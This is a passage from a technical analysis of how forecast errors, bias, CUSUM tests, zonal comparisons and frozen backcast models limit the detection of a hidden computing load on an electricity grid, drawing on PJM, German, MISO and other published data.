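Treating correlated hours as independent has also caused problems in measuring the savings from energy-efficiency projects. Engineers fit a model to a building's earlier consumption and compare later consumption with it, looking for a drop instead of a rise. *Evaluation of methods to assess the uncertainty in estimated energy savings* tested the standard methods on 69 commercial buildings and found that they tended to understate the uncertainty, especially with hourly models, whose errors are more strongly correlated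 than those of daily models.

Some correlations fade so slowly that no fixed correction works, a property called long memory. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, describe it as autocorrelations whose sum does not converge. If the correlation between errors h days apart fell in proportion to 1/√h, the standard error would shrink with the fourth root of the number of days instead of the square root. The threshold would then fall from 0.93 GW after 30 days to about 0.5 GW after a year, instead of 0.27 GW.

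PJM's errors may not follow the simple model either. When *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* replaced its more flexible description of persistence with one whose correlations fade as they do in the simple model, forecast error rose by 7.1% in PJM but only 1.7% in New England.

### Why longer averaging stops helping

Averaging reduces only the part of the error that changes sign. Any *bias*, the part that keeps the same sign, remains. If a forecast is always 500 MW too low, the mean error after ten years is still 500 MW, the same as if someone had switched on a 500 MW load.

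A known, constant bias is harmless because the analyst can subtract it. The difficulty is that the bias may change between the period used to measure it and the period under test. Let b be the standard deviation of whatever bias remains after the subtraction. It adds to the random error as follows:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}} + b^2}$$

Only the first term shrinks as n grows. The table applies this to the 100 GW grid, where b is 0.5% of load, or 500 MW.

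| Days of data | Threshold with no bias (GW) | Threshold with 0.5% bias uncertainty (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.73 | 3.93 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 1.55 |
| 90 | 0.54 | 1.35 |
| 365 | 0.27 | 1.27 |
| 1,095 | 0.15 | 1.25 |

With this much uncertainty about the bias, the threshold never falls below 2.49 × 500 ≈ 1,240 MW. Extending the data from 30 days to a year lowers it by 280 MW, and adding two more years lowers it by about another 20 MW. No amount of averaging would reveal the million computers, whose 300 MW load is smaller than the bias uncertainty.

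German data show that a bias of this size is realistic. Möbius and colleagues compared the operators' day-ahead forecasts with actual load for Germany and Luxembourg from 2016 to 2019 and found that the forecasts were too low by an average of 881 MW, or 1.56% of mean load.

| Year | Average error (MW) | Change from the year before (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | +1,555 | |
| 2017 | +447 | −1,109 |
| 2018 | +299 | −148 |
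| 2019 | +1,223 | +924 |

Nothing suggests that a hidden load caused this. A load that stayed on would not have made the average error fall by 1,109 MW and then rise by 924 MW. The forecasts also tended to be too low on weekdays and too high at weekends, especially on Saturdays.

The random errors were too small to explain the changes. Their hourly standard deviation was about 2,150 MW, so with r = 0.3 chance should shift a yearly average by about 150 MW at most. An analyst who had measured the bias in 2018 and subtracted it in 2019 would have found an apparent new load of 924 MW, equivalent to three million computers. This is more than four standard errors above zero, so the test would have falsely detected a new load.

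The four yearly averages have a standard deviation of about 600 MW, or 1.1% of a mean load of roughly 56,500 MW. That percentage is about twice the 0.5% bias uncertainty assumed in the 100 GW example. Using this standard deviation as b would put the German threshold at 1.5 GW or more, on a grid little more than half the size of the one in the example. Four values give only a rough estimate, but they suggest that 0.5% is optimistic for forecasts like these.

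Möbius and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. For each of the 168 hours of the week, they subtracted the average error of the past year, then used recent errors to predict part of what remained. Over 2017 to 2019 this reduced the average error from +656 to −99 MW and cut the mean squared error by 38%. In 2017, however, the correction overshot by 229 MW because its one-year window still contained the large errors of 2016. Because the window moves forward each day, the correction would also gradually remove a hidden load along with the bias. Freezing the correction would keep the load visible, but a bias estimate frozen at the end of 2016 would have been wrong by 1,109 MW over the following year.

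The size of the bias varies a lot between operators. In *Short-Term Load Forecasting Error Distributions and Implications for Renewable Integration Studies*, Hodge, Lew and Milligan (2013) found that California's day-ahead forecasts for 2010 had an average bias of 85 MW, or 0.3% of mean load, while New York's had an average bias of 447 MW, or 2.4%. California's bias rose to 182 MW for forecasts made two days ahead, so switching between published forecasts can introduce an apparent load. Agdas and Barooah found that California's mean forecast error was considerably larger in 2019 than in 2018 or 2020.

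Bias can come from the operator's practices as well as from its model. *Targeted Residual Analysis* found that MISO, the operator for much of the central United States, typically underestimated load in its forecasts. The study names the forecast horizon, flaws in the model, and deliberate distortion as three general sources of error. If an operator biases its forecasts on purpose, a change of policy shifts the average error abruptly.

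A mismatch between data series can have the same effect. *EnergyBench* (2026), a benchmark of day-ahead forecasts for European power markets, reports that one Danish wind forecast had run at about 0.8 of measured output for two years. The gap arose because the forecast and the measurements covered different things. An analyst could correct for such a steady gap. Dutch data in the same benchmark changed definition partway through its first month, and a similar change in the load data could look like a load switching on.

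### Watching every day

So far the analyst has tested one date chosen in advance. A body that monitors a grid has no such date and would have to keep testing. If it tested every day's error at the 5% level, it would get about 0.05 × 365 ≈ 18 false alarms a year even with no hidden load. Testing a separate 30-day average twelve times a year would reduce this to 0.6 a year, but there would still be a 46% chance of at least one.

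A higher cutoff reduces false alarms but raises the smallest load that a single day would reveal. For daily tests to give one false alarm a year, the false-alarm rate has to be 1/365, or 0.27%. This raises the multiple for false alarms from 1.645 to 2.78 and the smallest detectable load from 3.7 to 5.4 GW.

Even this assumes that errors are normally distributed. Hodge and colleagues found that forecasts for California and New York also had more very large errors than a normal distribution predicts. In the earlier illustration, where errors are three times as large on one day in ten, a cutoff meant to give one false alarm a year would give about four. Averaging over many days reduces this problem because one extreme day has less effect.

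A *cumulative-sum test* (CUSUM) is better suited to continuous watching, because it adds up evidence from day to day and does not need a starting date. It works in four steps:

1. Choose the load to look for, and set an allowance k equal to half of it. For a 1,000 MW load, k is 500 MW.
2. Start a running total at zero.
3. Each day, add that day's error minus the allowance. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
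4. Raise an alarm when the total passes a limit h.

Without a hidden load, the total loses 500 MW on an average day and keeps returning to zero. With a load of 1,000 MW, it gains 500 MW on an average day and eventually passes the limit. Here is an invented week:

| Day | Error (MW) | Error minus allowance (MW) | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −900 | −1,400 | 0 |
| 2 | +700 | +200 | 200 |
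| 3 | +1,900 | +1,400 | 1,600 |
| 4 | −400 | −900 | 700 |
| 5 | +2,300 | +1,800 | 2,500 |
| 6 | +1,600 | +1,100 | 3,600 |
| 7 | −200 | −700 | 2,900 |

If an alarm followed some weeks later without another reset, the day after the last zero (here, day 2) would be a rough estimate of when the load started.

The limit h determines the false-alarm rate. On the 100 GW grid, an average of one false alarm a year requires a limit of about 14,000 MW for this test, nearly five times the total on day 7. That figure comes from a standard approximation for normal errors. It is rough because it accounts for autocorrelation by raising the daily standard deviation from 1,500 MW to 1,500 × √(1.3/0.7) ≈ 2,040 MW. The next table uses the same approximation, with a separate allowance and limit for each size of load.

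| Load (MW) | Days needed for an 80% chance, known start date | Average days to a CUSUM alarm, one false alarm a year | Average days to a CUSUM alarm, one false alarm in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 24 | 43 |
| 500 | 103 | 58 | 125 |
| 300 | 287 | 99 | 261 |

The test with a known start date is not directly comparable with the CUSUM, because its column gives the time needed for an 80% chance of detection and the CUSUM columns give the average time to an alarm. At 300 MW, an alarm would come after 99 days on average with the million computers running and after a year on average without them, so it would be fairly weak evidence that the computers exist.

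If the monitoring body wants an alarm within 30 days on average, the smallest sudden load it can detect is about 0.86 GW if it accepts one false alarm a year, and 1.24 GW if it accepts one in ten years. A one-off test with a known start date had a 30-day threshold of 0.93 GW.

The CUSUM is very sensitive to bias. If the forecast drifts until it is 500 MW too low, the average error equals the allowance in the 1,000 MW test, so the running total no longer tends to fall back to zero. False alarms would then come about every two months instead of once a year. A monitoring body could raise the allowance to cover the likely bias, but it would then find small loads much more slowly or not at all.

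Simulating forecast errors is a more reliable way to set the limit than using the approximation. *Joint Seasonal ARMA Approach for Modeling of Load Forecast Errors in Planning Studies*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, measured the average, spread, autocorrelation and time-of-day bias of day-ahead errors in several grid areas. It then built a model that generates artificial errors with the same properties. An analyst could run the CUSUM on thousands of artificial years with no hidden load and raise the limit until false alarms became acceptably rare. The simulation would have to include any bias that drifts as Germany's did.

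### Telling computers from other loads

A successful test shows that demand has risen relative to the forecast, but not which equipment is responsible. A new factory, a change in working habits, faulty rooftop panels or an error in a tie-line meter could all raise measured net load.

In spring 2020, changes in habits alone altered forecast errors. Agdas and Barooah found that day-ahead errors in Florida and New York grew after the stay-at-home orders. By May, errors had returned to their earlier level in New York but not in Florida. After correcting for weather in one small Florida area, they found that demand there had risen. A test run on that area would have found extra load lasting for weeks, which changed habits could explain without any new computers.

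The shape of the extra load over the day might narrow down the causes. Solar panels affect only daylight hours, heating and cooling follow the temperature, and electric cars often charge at night. Computers that run continuously add the same amount to every hour. *Distribution and Management of Datacenter Load Decoupling* (2025) describes cloud data centers as a highly fixed load. Their owners try to keep expensive equipment busy, and idle servers still account for 60% of energy use in commercial clouds. *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026) reports that data centers served by the Virginia utility Dominion draw about 5 GW, or 15 to 20% of system demand, and that their load is relatively insensitive to temperature outside summer.

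Checking whether an extra load is flat takes more data than detecting it. One way is to average the forecast errors separately for day and night and compare how much each average has increased. Assume that on the 100 GW grid each half-day average has a standard deviation of 1,800 MW and that the two have a correlation of 0.4, which is consistent with a standard deviation of 1,500 MW for the whole day. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of about 1,970 MW. By the threshold formula, a day-night difference would have to be at least 1.2 GW to be detectable after 30 days, or 0.35 GW after a year. A load that draws 1,300 MW by day and 700 MW at night averages 1,000 MW, so a month of data would probably be enough to detect it, but establishing that it is not flat would take about four months.

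A bias that is the same in every hour cancels out of the comparison, although it does limit the search for the load itself. But biases vary by hour. Germany's averaged 1,180 MW at 7 p.m., a third more than the overall average. In California, Hodge and colleagues found that forecasts tended to be too low during the morning rise in demand and too high late on summer nights. *Targeted Residual Analysis* found most of MISO's errors between 1 and 4 a.m., when an analyst might hope to find a constant load most easily. The analyst would have to measure the daily pattern of the bias beforehand and assume that it did not change.

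Even a perfectly flat increase in demand would not identify computers as the cause. *Industrial electrification in the era of data centers* (2026), a study of how to place large new loads on the grid, assumes the same constant load profile all year for data centers and electrified oil refineries. Refineries do run day and night, as do many other industrial plants.

AI computing does not always draw flat power either. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) builds a benchmark from the measured power of chips in an AI cluster. It scores forecasts partly on how well they predict ramps and peaks, which would serve little purpose if the power never changed. These variations might average out across many independent machines, but the power drawn by machines working on the same job could rise and fall together. A flat profile is therefore evidence of computing but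 not proof, and a varying profile does not rule computing out.

Some flat changes in a demand series do not come from any change in equipment use. Each autumn, NESO raises the figure it assumes for power stations' own consumption, which adds 100 MW to its Transmission System Demand series in every hour. A third of a million computers would add as much.

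## Choosing between the whole system and smaller areas

The thresholds calculated so far apply to the load of a whole 100 GW grid. Operators also measure load by zone, often the territory of one utility, and forecast errors are smaller in megawatts for a zone than for the grid. A 1 GW load inside a single 5 GW zone would be much easier to see in that zone's data. If the load is spread across the whole grid, zone data help far less, because each zone contains only part of the load.

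### How the error shrinks as areas grow

Sevlian and Rajagopal (2017), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting*, measured how forecast error changes with the size of a group of customers. They had a year of hourly meter readings, from August 2010 to July 2011, for more than 180,000 customers of Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility in northern California. They drew random groups of homes, from a single home up to about 100,000, with fifty groups of each size. After forecasting every group's load with the same method, they fitted a curve to the errors:

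$$\text{CV}(W) = \sqrt{\frac{a_0}{W^p} + a_1}$$

- CV, the coefficient of variation, is the root-mean-square forecast error as a percentage of mean load. For normal errors without bias it is about 1.25 times the MAPE.
- W is the group's mean load in kWh per hour, which is the same as kW.
- $a_0$ sets the size of the error that shrinks as the group grows. Its square root is roughly the percentage error for one home, since an average home in the data used 1.05 kW.
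- p is the speed at which that error shrinks. It would be 1 if customers' errors were independent.
- $a_1$ is the part of the squared error that stays the same however large the group becomes.

The simplest of their models predicts the next hour from the current hour and the same hour a day earlier. Its fitted values are √$a_0$ = 53.8%, p = 0.89 and √$a_1$ = 2.13%, which give these errors:

| Mean load of the group | Homes, roughly | Shrinking part of the error (%) | Total error (%) |
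|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW | 1 | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| 100 kW | 100 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 100 MW | 100,000 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Forecast error has a part that shrinks as customers are added and a part that doesn't. Sevlian and Rajagopal estimate that the two are equal at about 2.2 MWh an hour, or some 2,000 homes. Their printed parameters imply about 1.4 MWh, but either figure is tiny next to a grid zone's load. Beyond this point, adding customers barely reduces the percentage error, which never falls below 2.1%. If all the errors had been independent, a 100 MW group would have had an error of about 0.2%.

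The million 300 W computers in the earlier examples, spread evenly over a 100 GW grid, would add 0.3% to the load of every area. In a group of 1,000 homes, ten computers would add 3 kW, compared with a forecasting error of 33 kW. In a group of 100,000 homes, the computers would add 300 kW, compared with an error of about 2,150 kW. Their load rises from one eleventh of the error to about one seventh, and doesn't rise further in larger groups.

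### Why some error remains

An appendix to the scaling-law paper derives the remainder. Suppose N customers each use μ on average, their individual errors have variance σ², and any two customers' errors have a covariance γ. Let δ be the typical amount, per customer, by which the model misjudges the average pattern of consumption. The squared relative error of the group is then roughly

$$\frac{N\sigma^2 + N^2(\gamma + \delta^2)}{(N\mu)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N\mu^2} + \frac{\gamma + \delta^2}{\mu^2}$$

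The first term on the right shrinks as customers are added, and the second does not depend on N. If the second term is above zero, customers' errors are correlated, the model is biased, or both. The fitted curve cannot separate these causes.

Since δ depends on the model, a better model leaves a smaller remainder. Adding one more past hour to the simplest model reduced the remainder from 2.13% to 1.25%. The forecast horizon matters even more. With a model that used the three latest hours, the remainder was 1.3% for forecasts one hour ahead, 5.3% for two hours and 10.9% for four.

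For day-ahead forecasts, Sevlian and Rajagopal used a different model, which also takes temperature as an input, and the remainder was 6.47%. An operator's day-ahead error should be compared with this figure rather than with 2.1%. PJM's hourly MAPE of 1.5% corresponds to a CV of about 1.9%, and NESO's 2.8% to about 3.5%, so both operators do much better than the day-ahead model. Sevlian and Rajagopal say that forecasters who tune a method to one dataset clearly outperform their general-purpose models. PJM's area is also so large that a temperature forecast can be too warm in Chicago and too cool in New Jersey, and the resulting errors can partly offset each other, while all of the paper's customers live in one part of California.

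The paper's random groups also differ from real areas because they mixed homes from 408 zip codes, whereas a substation serves neighbors who all get the same thunderstorm. An area's climate affects the remainder too. With the simplest model, the remainder was 2.48% for coastal customers and 1.94% for inland ones.

### Published errors for zones and substations

Day-ahead errors published for real areas follow the expected order, with the largest percentages in the smallest areas.

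| Area | Lowest day-ahead MAPE (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | 1.5 | PJM's monthly figures |
| Great Britain | 2.8 | NESO's monthly figures |
| 37 utility zones in the central United States | 4.2 | Triebe and colleagues |
| 115 Swiss postal-code areas | 7.7 | Chattopadhyay and colleagues |
| 387 British local substations | 15.0 | Chattopadhyay and colleagues |
| 485 British low-voltage feeders | 20.6 | Chattopadhyay and colleagues |

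The American figures come from *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025), by Triebe, Passow and colleagues, who worked with MISO. They trained their models on data from 2018 to 2020 and tested them on the first nine months of 2021. The best model had an average error of 78 MW per zone, which suggests that a typical zone draws about 2 GW.

The Swiss and British figures come from *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues, 2026). At the substations and feeders, the lowest overall error came from a simple rule that forecasts each half-hour's demand as the average for that time of day over the past week. That forecast would fully include a new load within a week, so the load would no longer show up as an error. For the more advanced models, the researchers chose forecasts above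 the median to avoid underestimating peaks, so a new load would first have to cancel that built-in overestimate.

A zone's forecast error depends on more than its size. The blog post *Factors Affecting Load Forecast Accuracy* (2017) reports that one method gave very different results across the 20 zones of a forecasting competition, with errors of 10% to over 100% in the industrial zones. It adds that, among areas with the same load, errors are typically larger where the territory is larger or the weather changes faster. A monitoring body would therefore need a separate threshold for each zone.

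### Twenty zones with a shared error

To see what zone data adds, divide the 100 GW grid into 20 zones of 5 GW. Each zone's daily error has a standard deviation of 125 MW, or 2.5% of its load, and any two zones' errors have a correlation of 0.5. These are assumptions, and the 2.5% may be optimistic given MISO's results, although its zones are mostly smaller and its error is hourly. The standard deviation of the grid's error is

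$$\sigma_{\text{grid}} = 125 \times \sqrt{20 + 20 \times 19 \times 0.5} = 125 \times \sqrt{210} \approx 1{,}810 \text{ MW}$$

If the zones' errors were independent, the second term under the root would be zero and the result would be 125 × √20 ≈ 560 MW. A correlation of 0.33 would give the 1,500 MW assumed earlier for this grid.

A 1 GW computing load in one zone is 8 times that zone's daily error, so a single day would reveal it. The same load spread evenly across 20 zones adds 50 MW to each, which is 0.4 times the zone's error. The full load is 0.55 times the error for the whole grid, so the total is a slightly better place to look. If the zones' errors were independent, the load would be 1.8 times the grid's error.

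Testing twenty zones produces more false alarms, as testing every day does. To keep the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, each zone has to be tested at the 0.25% level. By the threshold formula, the smallest load detectable from one day's data then rises from 310 MW, the figure for a known zone, to about 460 MW.

### How strongly errors are correlated

The correlation of 0.5 is harder to check than the size of the errors. *Wind and Load Forecast Error Model for Multiple Geographically Distributed Forecasts* (2010), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, notes that load errors can be closely correlated across zones. *Efficient and Robust Equilibrium Strategies of Utilities in Day-ahead Market* (2019) also says that utilities' errors are usually positively correlated. *Risk-Constrained Microgrid Reconfiguration Using Group Sparsity* (2013), however, which concerns small local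 networks, treats load errors as roughly uncorrelated between places.

These statements can all be true, because averaging over customers removes their individual errors and leaves the shared ones. The day-ahead fit for Pacific Gas and Electric implies a correlation of at most about 0.01 between the errors of two single homes (the remainder's 41.9 out of a total squared error of about 3,600). Triebe and colleagues provide a rough figure for somewhat larger areas. They forecast every bus (a connection point on the grid) of one MISO utility, with average loads of 0.16 to 37 MW per bus. The typical hourly error was 0.58 MW at a bus and 18.7 MW for the utility's total. With at least 100 buses, this implies an average correlation of no more than about 0.1 between bus errors. If the errors at 100 equal buses were independent, the typical error in their total would be only 5.8 MW.

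The correlation between areas' forecast errors therefore grows with the size of the areas, and a value of 0.5 is plausible for zones of several gigawatts. In the hours when the utility's total error was large, the forecasts for most of its buses were wrong in the same direction.

Carmona and Yang (2021), in *GLASSO Model for Electric Load and Wind Power*, studied the day-ahead forecast errors of ERCOT's West, North, South and Houston zones in 2018 and 2019. After accounting for the other zones, they found that errors were more strongly related in zones that border each other. They found a similar pattern in New York. Zones far apart should therefore provide more independent evidence than neighbors.

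As in PJM and Britain, extreme errors were more common in the Texas zones than a normal distribution predicts. In most cases, the excess was greater for errors in which demand exceeded the forecast, which is the kind of error a hidden load would cause. Errors may be closer to normal for smaller groups of customers, since *Distribution System Load and Forecast Model* found that they were close to normal for groups of more than 500.

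### Comparing zones with one another

Subtracting one zone's forecast error from another's can remove the weather error they share. If a heat wave pushes demand above the forecast in all 20 zones, the differences between their errors stay about the same, and a zone with a new computing load stands out.

In the example, each zone's error has a part common to all zones and a part of its own. With a correlation of 0.5 between zones, each part has a standard deviation of 125 × √0.5 ≈ 88 MW. Subtracting the average error of the other 19 zones removes the common part and leaves an error with a standard deviation of about 91 MW. A 1 GW load in one zone is then 11 times the standard deviation, up from 8 times. If the correlation were 0.9, the standard deviation would fall to 41 MW, so the comparison helps most where zones share most of their error.

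This comparison cannot detect a load spread evenly over all the zones. The load adds 50 MW to every zone's error, so subtracting one zone's error from another's cancels it, along with the effect of the heat wave. The table gives the size of a 1 GW load relative to one day's noise in each test.

| Location of the 1 GW load | Zone's own error | Whole grid's error | Zones with the load compared with zones without it |
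|---|---|---|---|
| One zone | 8.0 | 0.55 | 11 |
| Ten zones, 100 MW each | 0.8 | 0.55 | 2.5 |
| All 20 zones, 50 MW each | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0 |

In the example, all zones have equally large errors and the same correlation with each other, so no weighting of the zones estimates a load spread evenly across them more precisely than their plain sum. Zone data therefore adds nothing to the grid total in this case. Real zones differ, and giving more weight to the predictable ones would help somewhat.

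Loads are rarely spread perfectly evenly, though, and any unevenness creates differences between zones. The 2.5 in the middle row applies if the analyst knows which ten zones to compare, but a month of data would make that knowledge less important. After 30 days, with the same day-to-day correlation of 0.3, the noise in each zone's average falls to 22 MW. The ten zones with the load would sit about 100 MW above the other ten, a gap easily visible on a chart. This works only if the zones' biases stay fixed. A bias that drifts by 0.5% of load would move a 5 GW zone's average by 25 MW, and ordinary changes such as a new factory could move it further. Zones where registered data centers are growing would also stand out.

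Backcasting each zone with a model built before the load appeared would remove weather error without also removing a load spread evenly across zones. If this halved the common part of the error in the example, the standard deviation of the grid's error would fall from 1,810 MW to about 970 MW, and an evenly spread 1 GW load would be about as large as one standard deviation of the daily error.

A different grid can also serve as the comparison, but only if it doesn't have the same load. If a neighboring operator's customers had installed the same computers, comparing against its grid would hide them, just as comparing against the other zones does.

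### What finer data would add and who can get it

Zone data is the easiest to get. New York's operator, NYISO, forecasts load in each of its eleven zones from that zone's weather and adds the results to get the state total. Anyone with zone loads and weather records could build similar forecasts and freeze them before the test date.

Bus data would reveal smaller concentrations. If 300 MW of computers sat behind 100 buses like those of the MISO utility, each bus would carry 3 MW extra, about five times its typical hourly error. If the same computers were spread evenly over the grid, they would add 30 kW to a 10 MW bus, or a twentieth of that error, which is a smaller fraction than on the whole grid. The grid would have about 10,000 such buses, so testing them all with an overall false-alarm rate of 5% would mean raising the cutoff for each from 1.645 to about 4.4 standard errors.

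Finer data would also improve the forecast of the total, but only a little. When Triebe and colleagues forecast the buses in groups and added up the results, the utility's mean absolute error was 9% lower and its root-mean-square error 5% lower than with a single forecast of the total. A similar gain would lower the 30-day threshold on the 100 GW grid from 0.93 GW to between 0.85 and 0.88 GW.

Operators such as MISO already collect bus loads, so a monitoring body would need permission to use the data more than it would need new meters. Outsiders can rarely get this data. Triebe and colleagues say that public bus-level datasets are lacking, and they withhold the utility's name and the exact number of buses to protect its customers. For the same reason, PJM's *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026) leaves out the large-load history of the Baltimore zone, which would reveal a single customer's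 consumption.

Some local data is nevertheless public. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the total consumption and number of meters that the Swiss utility CKW publishes for each postal-code area. The number of meters matters because meters sometimes fail to report. When they start reporting again, the total rises as if a load had switched on, but consumption per meter hardly changes.

Individual meters would give the most detail, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that privacy rules often keep even network companies from using them in daily operations. One 300 W machine running all day would raise an average Californian home's consumption by almost 30%, which a few months of readings might well show. An electric heater or a car charger can raise it by a similar amount, so a search of individual meters would also flag many households that had only bought one of those.

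## Detecting a load that grows over months or years

The thresholds so far apply to a load that reaches full power on one day, but a load can also build up slowly as people buy machines one at a time. Published day-ahead errors are nearly useless for detecting this kind of growth because forecasters keep correcting their models to match recent load.

### How updated forecasts absorb growth

Take a forecast that removes a fraction k of its last error each day. Let $L_t$ be the hidden load on day t and $e_t$ the error that it causes. Each day the correction removes $k e_t$, and any growth in the load adds to what is left:

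$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t + (L_{t+1} - L_t)$$

If a forecast corrects a fraction k of its error each day, the error from a load that appears all at once and then stays constant is multiplied by 1 − k every day. With k = 0.2, the error after ten days is 0.8¹⁰, or 11% of the load. If the load instead grows by g megawatts a day, the error rises until the daily correction equals the daily growth, at $e = g/k$. A load growing by 10 MW a day, or 3.65 GW a year, therefore produces an error that levels off at 10/0.2 = 50 MW.

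| Days since the start | Error from a sudden 300 MW load (MW) | Size of a load growing by 10 MW a day (MW) | Error from the growing load (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 240 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 98 | 50 | 34 |
| 10 | 32 | 100 | 45 |
| 20 | 3 | 200 | 49 |
| 365 | 0 | 3,650 | 50 |

By the end of the year, the growing load is twelve times larger than the sudden one, yet the forecast error it causes never exceeds 50 MW. Ordinary changes in forecast bias are much larger. Germany's average forecast error changed by between 148 and 1,109 MW from one year to the next. A load would have to grow by 36.5 GW a year to cause an error of 500 MW, the bias uncertainty assumed earlier for the 100 GW grid.

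k = 0.2 is only an illustration. With k = 0.05, the forecast would correct itself more slowly and leave an error of 200 MW. In either case, most of the growth ends up in the correction. With k = 0.2, the forecast has risen by 3,600 MW after a year to follow the load, but it has also followed the seasons, the economy and everything else that changed.

### Forecast errors during the pandemic

The spring of 2020 provides a rough test of absorption, because demand changed quickly and stayed changed for months. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations*, calculated the MAPE of day-ahead forecasts for the seven US wholesale markets. The table shows each month's error in 2020 minus the error in the same month of 2019, in percentage points, so a plus means the forecasts were less accurate in 2020.

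| Market | March | April | May | June | July 1–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | +0.7 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| MISO | +1.3 | +1.7 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| New England | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| New York | −0.5 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| PJM | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| Southwest Power Pool | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| ERCOT | −0.9 | +0.1 | +0.6 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
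| Mean | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The mean forecast error was 3.0 to 3.1% from March to May 2020, compared with 2.4 to 2.6% a year earlier. It fell to 2.8% in June, the same as in 2019, and to 2.4% in early July, compared with 2.6% in 2019. Demand was recovering over the same months, so the June and July figures alone don't show that the forecasts had adapted.

Texas and New York provide better evidence. ERCOT's backcast, which Ruan and colleagues cite, put weekly energy use 4 to 5% below normal in late April and 3 to 4% below in mid-May. If the forecasts had not adapted, they would have been too high by about that much on average, and the MAPE would have been at least about as large. ERCOT's April error was 2.3%, almost the same as a year earlier. In New York, demand from March to late May averaged 6.4% below 2019 levels, not corrected for weather, but the May error was only 2.0%,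 compared with 3.2% in May 2019.

Some of the evidence is less clear. PJM's errors stayed well above their 2019 level through June, which suggests slower correction or demand that kept changing. California's error peaked at 6.0% in May, the month its demand began to recover, and forecasts have to adjust to a recovery too. Agdas and Barooah found that New York's errors grew after its stay-at-home order, while Ruan and colleagues' figures for March and April are below those of 2019. Agdas and Barooah measured errors over the four weeks after the order, whereas Ruan and colleagues measured them by calendar month.

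Forecasters in 2020 also knew why demand had changed. Nobody would tell them about a hidden load, but an automatic correction works even when the cause is unknown.

### Comparing later load with a frozen model

Since the updated forecast follows the load, an analyst needs a model that does not. The method takes six steps:

1. Choose a base period that ends before the suspected growth and includes at least one full year of seasons.
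2. Fit a model of load to the weather, hour, day of the week and holidays in that period, leaving out recent load as an input.
3. Fix all the coefficients.
4. Feed the model the weather that actually occurred in a later period.
5. Subtract the model's result from actual load and average the gap over a month or a season.
6. Subtract growth that has a known cause. The remainder is unexplained growth.

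Agdas and Barooah call the result of step 4 a counterfactual demand, meaning the demand that would have occurred if nothing but the weather had changed. California's grid operator used this kind of comparison in 2020 and reported that hourly demand was 0.5 to 12% lower in the week after the stay-at-home order. PJM also makes this comparison. *Review of Summer 2025 Loads* (Mooney, 2025) runs PJM's model with the weather that actually occurred.

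Comparisons of load across years have to account for weather. The earlier invented grid has a baseline of 80,000 MW and a cooling coefficient of 50 MW per squared degree above 65 °F. Suppose its load was 104,200 MW on an 87 °F afternoon in the base year and 102,500 MW on an 85 °F afternoon two years later. Measured load fell by 1,700 MW, but the frozen model gives 100,000 MW for the cooler afternoon. The measured load is 2,500 MW above that, so load has grown after adjusting for weather.

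The same comparison would reveal the load that grew by 10 MW a day. After a year it would account for 3,650 MW of the gap but only 50 MW of the day-ahead error.

Several things must stay the same between the two periods:

- **The coefficients.** PJM refits its long-term model for each annual forecast. For the 2026 edition it used load from January 2016 to August 2025, according to Mooney (2026), in *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*. Any hidden load running by mid-2025 is therefore already in that model's history.
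- **The definition of load.** PJM builds its load history by adding estimated solar output and the reductions it paid customers to make back to metered load, as the American Public Power Association (2026) describes. A new method of estimating either would shift the series without any change in consumption.
- **The area and the weather stations.** If a utility joins the grid, or the analyst replaces a weather station, the gap changes.
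- **The treatment of known large loads.** PJM removes data-center load from its history before fitting the model, and then adds the accepted total back, according to its presentation on the 2026 forecast (PJM (2026)). It can only remove loads that utilities have reported, so a hidden one would stay in the history as ordinary demand.

Outsiders can do this with PJM's model. PJM's *Load Forecast Development Process* page provides the model's coefficients and residuals, along with the economic, solar and electric-vehicle data behind it. An analyst could keep one January's edition of the model and compare its forecasts with load in later years.

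A long-term model can also contain terms that fit a change without explaining it. In PJM's *2025 Long-Term Load Forecast Supplement* (2025), the equation for the number of residential customers has a term that equals 0 before 2021 and 1 from 2021 onward. The term fits whatever step occurred around 2021, regardless of cause. An analyst should look for such terms before treating a small gap as evidence that nothing new has appeared.

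Frozen models also go out of date. If more efficient air conditioners reduced the cooling coefficient of the invented grid by 2%, from 50 to 49, load on an 85 °F afternoon would fall by 400 MW, more than offsetting the 300 MW drawn by the million computers.

### Errors from weather normalization

*Weather normalization* adjusts past load to what it would have been in typical weather, so that an analyst can compare a hot year with a mild one. The adjustment depends on an estimate of how load responds to temperature, and an error in that estimate can look like growth or decline in load.

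*June Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) reports that during PJM's 2026 heat wave, the region's load-weighted average temperature rose from 90 °F on June 30 to 95 °F on July 1, and peak load rose from 149.7 to 161.6 GW. That is about 2.4 GW per degree, more than twice PJM's rough winter figure of 1 GW. At that rate, a half-degree error in the average temperature would put the normalized load for such a day off by about 1.2 GW.

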